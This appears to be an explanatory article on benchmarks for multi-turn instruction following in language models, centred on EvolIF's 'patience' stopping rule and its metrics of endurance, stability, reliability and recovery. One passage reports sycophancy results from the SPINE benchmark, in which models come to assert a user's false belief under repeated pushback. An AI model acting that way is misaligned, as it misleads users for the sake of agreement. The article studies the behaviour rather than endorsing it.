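# Patience-budgeted metrics for multi-turn instruction following: endurance, stability, reliability and recovery

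## Instruction following over many turns, and what fixed-length tests miss

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, to meet the requirements a user sets for its replies. These requirements are added to the task itself and may concern length, layout, wording, tone or audience. For example, a user may ask for a summary and require it to be in three bullet points. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test requests with an agreed way of scoring the replies. For some years, most of these benchmarks used single requests with one reply each. People rarely use a chatbot that way for long. They ask for a shorter reply or another format, move on to a different topic and later return to the old one.

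A conversation is harder than a single request because a requirement can stay in force long after the user stated it. In an example from *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026), the user asks for at most five sentences in every answer, chats for ten turns about other things, and then asks for the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. The model replies with thirteen sentences. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o kept to the limit 96% of the time when the limit and the question came in the same message, but only 63% of the time when other talk came between them. Gemini-2.5-Flash dropped much less, from 96% to 89%.

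### Turns, constraints and instructions

Requirements can also pile up and change. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a four-turn conversation, which runs roughly as follows.

| Turn | What the user asks for | Constraints in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rubric for teenagers on how to review a book, starting with a quotation | Start with a quotation |
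| 2 | Exactly three bullet points in it as well | Start with a quotation; three bullet points |
| 3 | Something new, about making a video game, in valid Markdown (a simple markup for formatting text) | Valid Markdown |
| 4 | Back to the rubric, now with five bullet points | Start with a quotation; five bullet points |

A **turn** is one user request and the model's reply to it. A **constraint** is one checkable requirement on a reply, such as "exactly three bullet points". The **instruction** at a given turn is the set of constraints in force, including earlier ones the user has not repeated. At turn 4 the user mentions only the bullet points, but the instruction contains two constraints because the quotation requirement from turn 1 still applies. The Markdown rule applies only to the video game, so it lapses when the user returns to the rubric.

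In a **correct turn**, the reply meets every constraint in force. In a **failed turn**, it misses at least one. At turn 4, a reply with five bullet points but no quotation fails, and so does a reply with a quotation but only three bullet points. The label covers only the constraints, so a dull or useless rubric that opens with a quotation and has five bullet points still counts as a correct turn.

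### Partial credit and strict credit

There are two common ways to turn such a record into a percentage. Take all the turns of all the conversations in a test and call their number N. At turn t, let kₜ be the number of constraints in force and sₜ the number that the reply meets. The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) gives partial credit:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ (sₜ / kₜ)

The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) gives credit only for correct turns:

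ISR = (number of turns where sₜ = kₜ) / N

Suppose a conversation of three turns goes like this:

| Turn | Constraints in force | Constraints met | Share met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% | Failed |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 80% | Failed |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 100% | Correct |

CSR is (0.75 + 0.80 + 1.00) / 3, or 85%. ISR is 1/3, or 33%. The model missed two of fourteen constraints, and the user had to repair two of the three replies.

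ISR can never be higher than CSR, because a correct turn adds a full point to both sums, while a failed turn adds nothing to ISR and usually something to CSR. CSR gives every turn the same weight, however many constraints the turn carries, so it differs a little from the plain share of constraints met, which here is 12 out of 14, or 85.7%.

The gap between CSR and ISR is large for real models. Jia and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and found that GPT-5 had a CSR of 88.57% but an ISR of 72.91%. It met nearly nine in ten constraints, yet failed more than a quarter of its turns. Mistral-Large-3 had a CSR of 68.34% and an ISR of 49.70%.

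The gap between CSR and ISR widens as each reply has to meet more constraints. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks with one, two or three constraints that a program could check. The share of individual constraints met (CSR) stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, but the share of tasks with every constraint met (ISR) fell from 33.4% to 20.5% and then to 12.5%. If two constraints each held independently at the highest rate, 40.1%, both would hold in only about 16% of tasks, fewer than the 20.5% observed. Misses evidently tend to occur in the same replies, so ISR can't be calculated from CSR alone, and a test has to report both.

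Partial and strict credit suit different purposes. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by a weighted form of partial credit, because it is easier to compare across tasks of different sizes, and uses strict credit to judge whether someone could use a reply as it stands. Tests that end a conversation after repeated failures need strict credit, because deciding when to stop requires a pass or fail at every turn.

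### The fixed-length tests

Much of the vocabulary of checkable constraints comes from IFEval, a benchmark built at Google and introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 single-turn prompts, which draw on 25 kinds of requirement that a short program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Zhou and colleagues call each requirement an "instruction"; the term used here is "constraint". They already scored models both by individual constraint and by whole prompt. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the constraints and got 76.89% of the prompts entirely right.

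*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used IFEval's prompts as opening requests and added two further turns, each with a new constraint, to make 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. Every model did worse with each turn. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, scored 0.877 on the first turn, 0.783 on the second and 0.707 on the third. Some of that decline comes from the scoring, which averages four accuracies. Two of them require the model to have followed every instruction from the first turn up to the current one, so a high score gets harder to reach as the conversation goes on.

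*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) went further, with 168 conversations averaging 6.96 turns. In some, a rule from the first turn binds all later replies, for instance that each must begin with a word starting with "c". In others, the user adds a constraint at every turn. Kwan and colleagues also wrote one-turn versions of most of the requests to measure how much the conversation lowered scores. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 scored only 0.33 points lower in conversation, while Llama-2-chat-13B scored 2.08 points lower.

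*StructFlowBench*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), has 155 conversations averaging 4.14 turns and reports both CSR and ISR. It focuses on how turns relate to one another, distinguishing whether the user is following up, refining, recalling something older or summing up. As an unusual control, it gives every model the same prepared history before each turn, in place of the model's own earlier replies.

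### What a fixed length leaves out

The first version of *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models master fixed-length tests quickly, that these tests don't measure how long a model can keep going, and that an accuracy figure doesn't show how the conversation unfolded.

There is good evidence that particular tests are saturated. By November 2026 Xu and colleagues had described frontier models as nearly perfect on IFEval, and seven of the 13 models that Li and colleagues tested on *StructFlowBench* had a CSR above 94%. But saturation is a much weaker objection to fixed length in general, because test makers can evidently make a fixed-length test hard by adding constraints or distractions. In the part of *ComplexIF* that programs check, conversations have fixed lengths of four to ten turns, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 48.4% of the tasks.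 In *Hy-MultiTurn*, whose conversations have fixed lengths of 12 to 76 turns, Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 met all requirements in 41.1% of its responses. Test makers do have to rebuild a fixed-length test each time models catch up, and a conversation that continues for as long as the model succeeds would save them some of that work.

A three-turn test can show that accuracy drops between turn 1 and turn 3, but not whether the same model would be useless by turn 6 or still usable at turn 40. One remedy is a longer test. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,400 conversations of 50 turns and scores every turn by the same all-or-nothing standard as ISR. With one constraint in force throughout, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when the user introduced them one after another.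 When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level. The age of a constraint and the number of others beside it therefore seem to matter more than the length of the conversation.

Xu and colleagues, however, found no effect of length between four and ten turns, and models met constraints from the opening turn as often as recent ones. Myung found no steady worsening with length in conversations of up to about a dozen turns. These conversations were short, and in *ComplexIF* strong models had written the earlier replies in advance, so a tested model never had to continue from its own mistakes. Even so, tests of how long a model lasts need to allow for the possibility that length alone does little harm at first.

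To see why order matters, suppose two models each answer ten turns and get seven right, giving both an ISR of 70%. Model A answers turns 1 to 7 correctly and fails turns 8, 9 and 10. Model B fails turns 2, 5 and 8 but recovers on the next turn each time. If the test counts only the last reply, A scores zero and B gets full marks. A prospective user couldn't tell from either metric that A is excellent for a short job but then breaks down, or that B slips every few turns and then recovers.

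Scoring every turn, as Multi-IF and *SEQUOR* do, helps only in part, because the published figure for each turn is an average over conversations. Suppose 100 conversations have an average accuracy of 50% at each of ten turns. Half the conversations could be entirely correct and the other half entirely wrong, or correct and wrong replies could alternate in all 100, with half starting on a correct reply. The averages don't distinguish between these cases, even though users would experience them differently.

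There is some evidence that failures within a conversation are linked. Kwan and colleagues examined 200 replies in which five models did far worse in conversation than on the one-turn version of the same request. Earlier errors in the conversation had misled the model in 48% of them, and the model had ignored an earlier instruction in 49.5%. The replies were chosen for the size of the gap, so the percentages are weak evidence about failures in general, but they show that one mistake can lead to another.

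Fixed-length tests still have a considerable advantage because every model answers the same number of turns. If one model has an ISR of 60% and another 70%, both scores come from the same test. In a test that stops after repeated failures, a weak model's conversations end early, so it never reaches the late requests that a stronger model may fail. *StructFlowBench* makes the comparison even tighter by using prepared histories, but it therefore can't measure how a model's own earlier errors affect its later replies. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), calls this kind of testing static and reserves "interactive" for settings in which the model's reply changes what comes next.

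### EvolIF and the four qualities

Jia and colleagues built the EvolIF benchmark in response to their own complaints. The group, based mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, posted the first version in November 2025 and published a larger one in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Its conversations move between topics and add, change and remove constraints, and a language model words each request as a user would. By default, a conversation continues until the model being tested fails three turns in a row. The ACL version has 150 conversations and results for ten models from 2025, of which GPT-5 lasted longest, at 19.32 turns on average.

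The record of correct and failed turns that such a test leaves behind bears on four different qualities:

- **Endurance:** how long a conversation lasts before repeated failure ends it.
- **Stability:** how long the longest unbroken run of correct turns is.
- **Reliability:** what share of the turns in a conversation are correct.
- **Recovery:** how often a correct turn comes directly after a failed one.

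These names follow the first version of EvolIF, except for reliability, which is called "robustness" in the 2025 version by Jia and colleagues and "stability" in the ACL version. In the ACL version, the longest unbroken run counts as a form of endurance.

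## How the test conversations are written and graded

A conversation that runs until the model fails needs an endless supply of requests and a grader that returns a pass or fail after every turn. In EvolIF, both depend on separating what the user wants from how the user says it. A program first chooses the user's topic and the constraints that apply, and stores them as structured data. A language model then turns this data into a chat message. Grading uses the stored constraints, so the grader doesn't have to infer them from the message.

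### Topics, instructions and constraints

The program tracks three layers. The top layer is the topic, such as a rubric for reviewing a book. The middle layer is the instruction. Each topic has its own instruction, which the program keeps when the conversation moves to another topic. The bottom layer holds the individual constraints and their settings, such as the number in "exactly five bullet points". Jia and colleagues took 541 topics from IFEval. One annotator removed the constraints from each prompt, GPT-4.1 (an OpenAI model) supplied keywords for each topic, and two more annotators checked the results.

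At every turn the program takes three steps, with chance deciding the outcome:

1. It continues the current topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one.
2. It adds, modifies or removes constraints in that topic's instruction.
3. It may change the settings of individual constraints, for example from three bullet points to five.

These steps can go on indefinitely. In an earlier version of the paper, Jia and colleagues called the resulting stream of requests "theoretically infinite", a phrase they dropped from the ACL version. But the difficulty of a single turn is capped at 12 constraints, because constraints fall into 12 groups and an instruction can contain at most one from each.

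The one-per-group rule is meant to prevent impossible requests, such as a reply in all capitals and all lower case. By the formal definition, no reply can satisfy two different constraints from the same group, but the actual groups are looser. Word count and paragraph count share a group, although a reply can easily have 200 words and three paragraphs. The simulated user therefore never asks for both, though real users often do.

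The rule also doesn't prevent clashes between groups. For example, "reply in JSON" and "start with an emoji" belong to different groups, but valid JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, can't begin with an emoji. Jia and colleagues describe no check for such pairs. They report that models often get a format's syntax wrong when the format is combined with other constraints, and some of these errors may be unavoidable. If a clash like this lasted three turns, it would end the conversation for every model.

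### From stored constraints to a user's message

Each conversation has one simulated user with a consistent way of writing. Jia and colleagues drew 500 personas from a public collection of invented Americans and had GPT-4.1 describe in a few phrases how each would write. These phrases affect only the user's messages and are separate from constraints on the style of the reply.

When the user starts a new topic, the language model that words the requests gets the topic, the full instruction and the persona's style. When the user continues a topic, the model gets the old and new instructions and words only the change. When the user returns to an old topic, the request must also make clear which topic the user means.

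In the paper's example conversation, the user's style is "playful and animated, informal with trending slang". The conversation includes the following requests, with other turns in between.

| Move | What the user asks for | Constraints in force |
|---|---|---|
| First request | A happy song for a proposal to build a playground at a local school | Happy tone |
| Continue | The word "kids" at the start of the reply | Happy tone; starts with "kids" |
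| New topic | A description of an Indian restaurant, aimed at senior readers | Suited to senior readers |
| Return to the playground | Exactly 12 bullet points | Happy tone; starts with "kids"; 12 bullet points; others added in between |

When the user returns to the topic of the playground, they ask the model to "hype it up" with 12 bullet points but don't repeat the rule about "kids". The messages can also include requests that no constraint covers. For example, the user wants the restaurant description to be "totally weird", but weirdness isn't on the list of constraints, so a sober description for older readers would pass.

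GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 each word some of the requests. Jia and colleagues used several models to reduce the risk of favouring those from the same family as the writer, and the scores do vary with the writer. Automatic checkers then search each message for keywords that should appear if it states the constraint, and for a concrete clue to the topic. If a message fails, the model rewrites it. After three unsuccessful attempts, a human annotator reviews the message and edits it if necessary.

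### How good the requests are

EvolIF's 150 conversations have 4,519 prepared turns, or about 30 each. Jia and colleagues discarded conversations that averaged fewer than two constraints per turn over the first 20 turns, because they would have been too easy. They estimate that generating the set costs about $7 in model fees, not counting the annotators' time.

The constraint checkers flagged 1.26% of the requests, or about 57. Annotators edited 40.36% of these, about 23 requests, and judged the rest to be false alarms in which the message expressed the constraint in unexpected words. The topic checkers flagged 0.73%, about 33 requests, and annotators edited ten of them. In all, annotators corrected fewer than 1% of the requests.

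Checkers can also miss errors, so two annotators read a random sample of 100 requests that had passed every check and found all 100 valid. This is good evidence that bad requests are rare, though the true error rate could still be up to about 3%, or nearly one faulty request per 30-turn conversation. The annotators checked only whether each message conveyed its topic and constraints. The paper has no figures on whether a reply could meet all the constraints at once.

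### How grading works

Ordinary programs grade nine of the 12 groups by counting words or bullet points, searching for keywords, or trying to parse the reply as JSON or another format. GPT-4.1 grades the other three groups, which concern emotion, style and the age of the intended reader. It scores the reply from 1 to 10 on the constraint, and a score above 6 passes.

One missed constraint fails the whole turn, so either kind of grader can fail a turn with a single verdict. When the conversation returns to the playground, a reply fails if it has 11 bullet points instead of the required 12, or if it has all 12 but GPT-4.1 rates its happiness a 6.

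Jia and colleagues graded ten models this way, all from 2025:

- **American:** OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, xAI's Grok-4-Fast and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick
- **Chinese:** DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi-K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, ByteDance's Seed-1.6 and MiniMax-M2
- **French:** Mistral-Large-3

Each model ran with its default settings and a system prompt, a standing message at the start that explained the task. The system prompt also affects the scores. The table lists the constraint groups from hardest to easiest and shows how often these models met the constraints in each.

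| Group | What it controls | Grader | Average of ten models | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Given keywords an exact number of times | Program | 35.57% | 9.27–90.67% |
| Case | Capital and small letters | Program | 58.86% | 42.47–77.71% |
| Length | Words, characters, sentences or paragraphs | Program | 65.88% | 56.13–80.42% |
| Age | Suitability for an age group | GPT-4.1 | 75.19% | 60.87–82.28% |
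| Format | JSON, HTML, XML, CSV or Markdown | Program | 75.32% | 55.28–88.55% |
| Countable items | Exact number of bullet points | Program | 75.53% | 49.42–86.52% |
| End | How the reply ends | Program | 77.46% | 60.38–90.74% |
| Start | How the reply begins | Program | 78.27% | 67.15–88.56% |
| Punctuation | Required or banned punctuation marks | Program | 83.01% | 66.49–94.73% |
| Emotion | Emotional tone | GPT-4.1 | 84.61% | 70.97–94.22% |
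| Style | Formal or informal, active or passive | GPT-4.1 | 85.07% | 79.30–89.20% |
| Forbidden | Banned keywords | Program | 88.90% | 79.90–99.20% |

Jia and colleagues label these figures ISR, but the figures evidently count single constraints rather than whole turns, since GPT-5 scores above its overall ISR of 72.91% in 11 of the 12 groups. Each model's figures also cover only the turns it reached.

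The order of the groups makes sense because a model has to keep count throughout the reply to use a keyword exactly four times, but not to avoid a word. A model that ignored the rule altogether would also often pass the check for a forbidden word by luck, but would seldom hit an exact count.

Exact keyword counts may have a disproportionate effect on the ranking. The average success rate on them was 35.57%, but GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and MiniMax-M2 succeeded 67% to 91% of the time, and the other seven models only 9% to 30%. Those three also had the longest conversations. If a keyword count stays in force for three turns and misses are independent, Grok-4-Fast, which met 9.27% of these constraints, would fail all three turns about 75% of the time, even if it got everything else right. For GPT-5, the chance would be below 0.1%.

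MiniMax-M2 was below the ten-model average in eight of the 12 groups, and Kimi-K2 beat it in eight. Yet MiniMax-M2's conversations lasted 11.75 turns on average, against 10.16 for Kimi-K2. Jia and colleagues attribute its high rank to the lack of sharp peaks and troughs in its results. A simpler explanation is that MiniMax-M2 met 66.92% of the exact keyword counts, while Kimi-K2 met 23.79%. Settling the matter would require rerunning the test without the keyword-count group, which the paper doesn't do.

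For the groups that GPT-4.1 judges, Jia and colleagues report no comparison between its verdicts and those of human readers. They acknowledge that the lower scores for age may partly reflect disagreement between models about what suits an age group. They also checked for bias towards GPT-5, which comes from the same company as the judge, and found no significant sign of it. GPT-5 came fifth on emotion, sixth on style and second on age. These results are reassuring but hardly conclusive, because there is no human ranking to compare them with.

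Language models make mistakes in this role. In *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated users, models picked out evidence from replies for a program to score, and they agreed with human reviewers in 88% to 90% of the cases the team audited. The tasks differ from EvolIF's, so the error rate may differ too. But under all-or-nothing grading, a single wrong verdict on tone can fail a reply that followed every instruction.

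### Whether the user reacts to the model

EvolIF's requests are evidently written before the test begins, since the benchmark has a definite number of prepared turns and annotators reviewed requests while building it. Each request also draws only on the topic, the old and new constraints and the persona's style, not on the tested model's reply or grade.

The user therefore never tells the model that it has failed. If the second reply about the playground doesn't start with "kids", the user carries on as if it had. To recover, the model has to get the next request right without being told about its mistake.

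Jia and colleagues are less clear about what happens when a model outlasts its prepared turns. They write that conversations "can be extended" for as long as the model succeeds, and the program could certainly do this by repeating its three steps. But they don't explain when they did so, or whether other models then received the same extra requests. This is also unclear from the published figures, because the total of 4,519 turns is only 19 more than 150 times 30, yet the survival curves run to turn 50. Perhaps some conversations had more prepared turns than others, or the total leaves out turns that the researchers added later. This matters most for the strongest models, because a conversation that ends when the requests run out shows only the minimum number of turns the model can last.

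### Scripted requests and live simulated users

A language model could play the user and react to each reply instead of following a script. Jia and colleagues decided against this because such conversations tend to wander and the model playing the user can introduce its own biases. EvolIF is a compromise between a live user and a prepared history like the one in *StructFlowBench*. The user follows a script, but the model being tested has to continue from its own earlier replies.

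The main advantage of a script is a fair comparison. Any two models that reach turn 12 of the same conversation face the same request with the same constraints in force. Annotators can check the requests in advance, and researchers can reuse them later to test new models. With a live user, a model might get a lower score because its replies led to harder requests.

The disadvantage is that people don't behave like this. They complain, repeat themselves, answer questions and sometimes settle for less than they asked for. *TurnFlow* includes some of this behaviour. After each reply, a language model identifies what the tested model did and what it missed. Fixed rules then determine the user's reaction, such as correcting a mistake or supplying missing information, and a language model writes the user's message.

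Chen and colleagues compared this live user with fixed messages that presented the same information from templates. Over 200 matched cases, models passed 36.5% with the live user and 43.5% with the fixed messages, a modest difference of 14 cases. They suggest that the fixed messages made the task easier by stating the requirements more plainly. *TurnFlow* grades only the final reply, often on whether the model noticed that a plan had become unworkable, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to EvolIF. The result still suggests that scripted tests can make models look better than they would with a user who reacts.

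Replaying the user messages from a live conversation with one model is a poor way to test another. Chen and colleagues took cases in which one model had passed and another had failed, then gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation. It now passed in 45.8% of cases. When they instead gave the successful model the messages from the failed conversation, it failed in 54.2% of cases. When a model received messages from its own earlier conversation, the result changed only 3.6% of the time. The recorded messages were reactions to the first model, and they evidently made the second more likely to get the same result. EvolIF's script avoids this problem because its requests don't depend on any model's replies.

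Simulating users live can cause problems, as Jia and colleagues feared. When Chen and colleagues gave a language model the full scenario and let it play the user freely, it often ended the conversation too early or let side issues crowd out the final test. Their rule-guided user was much more dependable. In a check on 100 scenarios, replacing the language model behind it changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%. The objection to simulated users is therefore much weaker when rules decide what the user does.

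In a test that ends after repeated failures, though, a live user would directly affect how long the conversation lasts. A user who complains about a missing "kids" also reminds the model of the rule, which makes the next turn easier, so the model's endurance would depend partly on how helpful the complaints were. The script is safer for ranking models by endurance, but it can't show whether a model corrects a mistake when someone points it out. A test could check that by keeping the script and adding the same brief complaint after every failed turn.

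## The patience rule: when a conversation is stopped

EvolIF's program can write requests indefinitely, so a separate rule has to end the conversation. Jia and colleagues base theirs on a counter called patience, which represents how much failure a user will put up with before leaving. It depends only on whether each turn succeeded or failed.

### The rule step by step

The tester chooses a maximum, P, and the test then runs as follows:

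1. Set the counter to P.
2. Send the next request and grade the reply.
3. If the turn failed, subtract one from the counter. If it was correct, set the counter back to P.
4. If the counter is at zero, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

EvolIF's default is P = 3, so a conversation ends the first time the model fails three turns in a row. As a formula, with pₜ for the counter after turn t and p₀ = P:

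pₜ = pₜ₋₁ − 1 if turn t failed

pₜ = P if turn t was correct

The conversation stops at the first turn where pₜ = 0.

The January 2026 version of the paper reverses the two cases, so the counter drops after a success and resets to P after a failure. Taken literally, the formula would end a perfect model's conversation after three turns and let a model that always fails continue forever. This must be a misprint, because Jia and colleagues write in the same passage that a series of consecutive failures ends the conversation, and GPT-5, the best model in that version, also had the longest conversations, averaging 18.54 turns. They corrected the formula in the ACL version, but anyone who rebuilds the test from the older text will need to correct it themselves.

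Two invented records illustrate the rule at P = 3. In the table, 1 is a correct turn and 0 a failed one.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Record A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patience left | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Record B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
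| Patience left | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | | | |

Both models get six turns right. Model B gets the first six right, then fails three times in a row, so its conversation stops at turn 9. Model A fails at turn 3 and again at turns 7 and 8, after which one more failure would end the conversation. Its correct reply at turn 9 restores all three points, and the conversation continues until turn 12.

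A single grading error can therefore shift the stopping point by several turns. If the grader wrongly failed A's turn 9, the conversation would end there, three turns early. If the grader wrongly passed B's turn 8, B would continue until at least turn 11.

Every conversation that the rule stops ends with P failed turns in a row, so even an excellent model can't finish one with a perfect record. The shortest possible conversation has P turns, all failed. If a model never failed P turns in a row, the conversation would go on forever, so testers also need a maximum number of turns. Conversations cut off at the maximum are censored, which means their true length is unknown.

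### Other ways to budget patience

The simplest alternative is to allow three failures in total, with no reset. Record A would then stop at turn 8, on its third failure, and record B would still stop at turn 9. With the same replies, A outlasts B by three turns under EvolIF's rule but stops one turn sooner than B under this one.

A stricter rule stops the conversation at the first failure. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. In one part of the test, a language model plays a user with a false belief, for instance that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The user disputes every reply with a new argument. A judge model scores how firmly the tested model holds to the correct position, from 4 down to 0. The conversation ends at the first 0, which the paper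 calls a collapse, or at turn 25.

A collapse is a much narrower failure than a missed constraint. The model has to assert the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, so a partial concession doesn't end the conversation. Even so, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 25% of the 100 questions with a false premise by turn 5, and on 65% by turn 25.

Stopping at the first collapse makes sense in *SPINE*, because one collapse is enough to show that a user can talk the model out of the truth. But the test then can't show whether the model would have recovered. It also depends heavily on the grader, since one false verdict of collapse would end a live run. In a check of 100 turns, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 88%. EvolIF's rule tolerates false failures better, because a wrongly failed turn ends a conversation only if it completes a run of three failures.

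Failures can also have different prices. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, tested agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as shopping for a user. The user's request is vague or mistaken, so the agent has to decide when to ask a question and when to act. Each step draws on a budget:

| What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Acts without involving the user, such as searching the shop | 0 |
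| Sends a malformed message | 1 |
| Asks the user a question | 2 |
| Proposes an answer that the user rejects | 4 |

The standard budget is 10 points, enough for five questions, or for two rejected answers and one question. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by a factor for the user's personality, from 0.7 for a "spontaneous" user to 1.2 for a "dependent" one. Nothing refills the budget. When it runs out, or at turn 40, the agent must submit a final answer, which may still be right. An accepted answer ends the task, so a record that mixes successes and failures, like A, couldn't arise.

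The aim here is to test whether an agent uses the user's patience well. On simulated shopping tasks, an agent that never asked questions scored 52.5% and finished with an average of 4.49 points left. The best of seven published methods for asking questions scored 56.0% and finished with 1.85. Asking helped much more on simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, where the best published method raised the success rate from 49.9% to 70.2%. EvolIF makes no allowance for such questions, so a model that responded to a request for 12 bullet points by asking what the user wanted would fail the turn.

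The idea of a patience budget is older than today's chatbots. Li, Park and colleagues (2021), in *DEUS*, proposed one for digital assistants such as Alexa. They assumed that a user starts with a budget that depends on how complex the task is, and that every turn uses up some of it, even a turn that goes well. The user leaves when the task is complete or the budget is gone. In symbols:

patience left after m turns = b(goal) − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

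Here b(goal) is the starting budget and each c is the amount one turn subtracts from it. In their simulations, the budget was the number of details in the user's goal plus the number of areas it covered, such as restaurants and taxis. One simulated user disliked replies with a lot of information, so each turn used up one point plus one for every detail the assistant gave or asked for. A goal with eight details in two areas would give a budget of 10 points, and an assistant that dealt with two details per reply would use up 3 points per turn.

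One assistant succeeded in 87.9% of dialogues with a user who cared only about finishing quickly, but in 11.1% with a user who disliked long replies. Patience was only part of the reason, because the second user also dealt with one question at a time, which made the dialogues longer. A third user had the same preferences as the second but also looked ahead, and left early if the remaining work seemed likely to take too much effort. With this user, success fell to 7.6%.

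Under the rule in *DEUS*, even a perfect conversation uses up patience, which suits a user with one task, such as booking a table. In EvolIF, correct turns use no patience. This suits a user who always has another request, and it lets a test continue as long as the model succeeds.

Another rule falls between a full reset and no reset. The conversation starts with three points, loses one for each failure and regains one for each correct turn, up to a maximum of three. The table shows where records A and B would stop under each rule that depends only on passes and failures.

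| Rule | Record A stops at turn | Record B stops at turn |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 3 | 7 |
| Three failures in total | 8 | 9 |
| Three points, with one back per correct turn | 11 | 9 |
| Three failures in a row (EvolIF) | 12 | 9 |

B's failures all come at the end, so three of the four rules stop it at the same turn. A's failures are spread out, so its length ranges from 3 to 12 turns depending on the rule. Conversation length in EvolIF therefore depends as much on how a model's failures are spaced as on how many there are. A user who needs every reply to be right would prefer B, while one who can discard a bad reply and carry on might prefer A.

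### The evidence for three in a row

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jia and colleagues justify the patience rule with two kinds of research. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 account of conversation, in which each speaker expects the other to cooperate. This gives a reason why a user would mind when a model ignores instructions, but it doesn't indicate how many times the user would forgive it.

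The second is research on frustration with computer systems. They cite two papers on detecting annoyance and frustration, one from 2002 that uses the sound of a person's voice and one from 2025. A method for detecting frustration doesn't provide a stopping point. Frustration can plausibly lead to leaving, but a person can also be annoyed and stay, or leave without any sign of annoyance.

The ACL version adds flow theory, psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's account of full absorption in an activity. As Jia and colleagues apply it, an absorbed user can withstand small disruptions but loses that absorption under prolonged failure. If that is right, it favours a rule that treats consecutive failures as worse than the same number spread out. But it would fit P = 2 or P = 5 just as well as P = 3, and it doesn't imply that one good reply fully restores a user's patience.

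Evidence from people who used chatbots is more informative. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 college students to report on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks, and analysed 194 of those conversations. The students' reports indicated failure in 45 of the 194, or about 23%. The failed conversations had a median of four user messages (average 6.11), compared with two (average 3.12) in the successful ones.

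Some of the students described giving up. One wrote that it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". Another got frustrated and went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well instead of leaving altogether. A third student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, despite finding about a tenth of the answers inaccurate.

The median of four messages isn't directly comparable to P = 3, because Ojewale and colleagues judged whether each conversation had failed as a whole and didn't count consecutive failed replies. Four messages could include anywhere from one to four bad replies. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the sample may leave out the ones they abandoned quickly and forgot. The study does show that many people keep trying after a disappointing reply, and that how long they keep trying varies a great deal. The standard deviation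 for failed conversations was 7.93 messages, which is larger than the average.

Some evidence suggests that people leave sooner. *DEUS* was built on assumptions about users, but *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) analyzes real programming conversations. Among unsatisfactory two-turn conversations, the most common kind was a "dual-turn low", which apparently means that both replies left the user dissatisfied. When users kept returning to the same starting point and rewording their request, repeated failures led them to break off abruptly. P = 2 might describe these users better than P = 3.

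The closest match to EvolIF's default comes from older research on a task-oriented chatbot, a type built for a limited set of jobs. Three consecutive exchanges without progress were among the signs that a user was about to abandon it. This finding offers real but limited support for stopping after three failures in a row. Some users may leave before that sign appears and others may stay after it, so it isn't a threshold. Rewording a message several times in a row was another sign, so the number of failures wasn't the only indicator. An exchange without progress is also a more serious failure than a reply with 11 bullet points instead of 12.

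What users write also helps to predict whether they will leave. *Predicting and Exploring Abandonment Signals in a Banking Task-Oriented Chatbot Service* trained a model on the conversations of 1,373 users of a bank's chatbot, combining the text of the messages with hand-designed features. The model predicted abandonment with an F1 score of 0.80 out of a possible 1. The text helped it catch more cases, and the designed features made its predictions more precise. Counting only failures would presumably miss some of this information.

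Jia and colleagues chose a P of 3 because it is practical and easy to interpret, and they write that there is no theoretical or empirical consensus on a universal value. They call P a "flexible evaluation lens" rather than a fixed assumption about how people behave, and other researchers can change it. They also accept that a real user's patience may grow during a conversation.

This is a good answer to objections about the number 3, and there are also practical reasons for choosing it. With P = 1, no conversation contains a recovery, because the conversation ends at the first failure. With P = 2, a model can recover from one failed turn but never from two in a row. A much larger P would make every model's conversations longer and the test more expensive. Even small changes in P can reorder models with similar scores.

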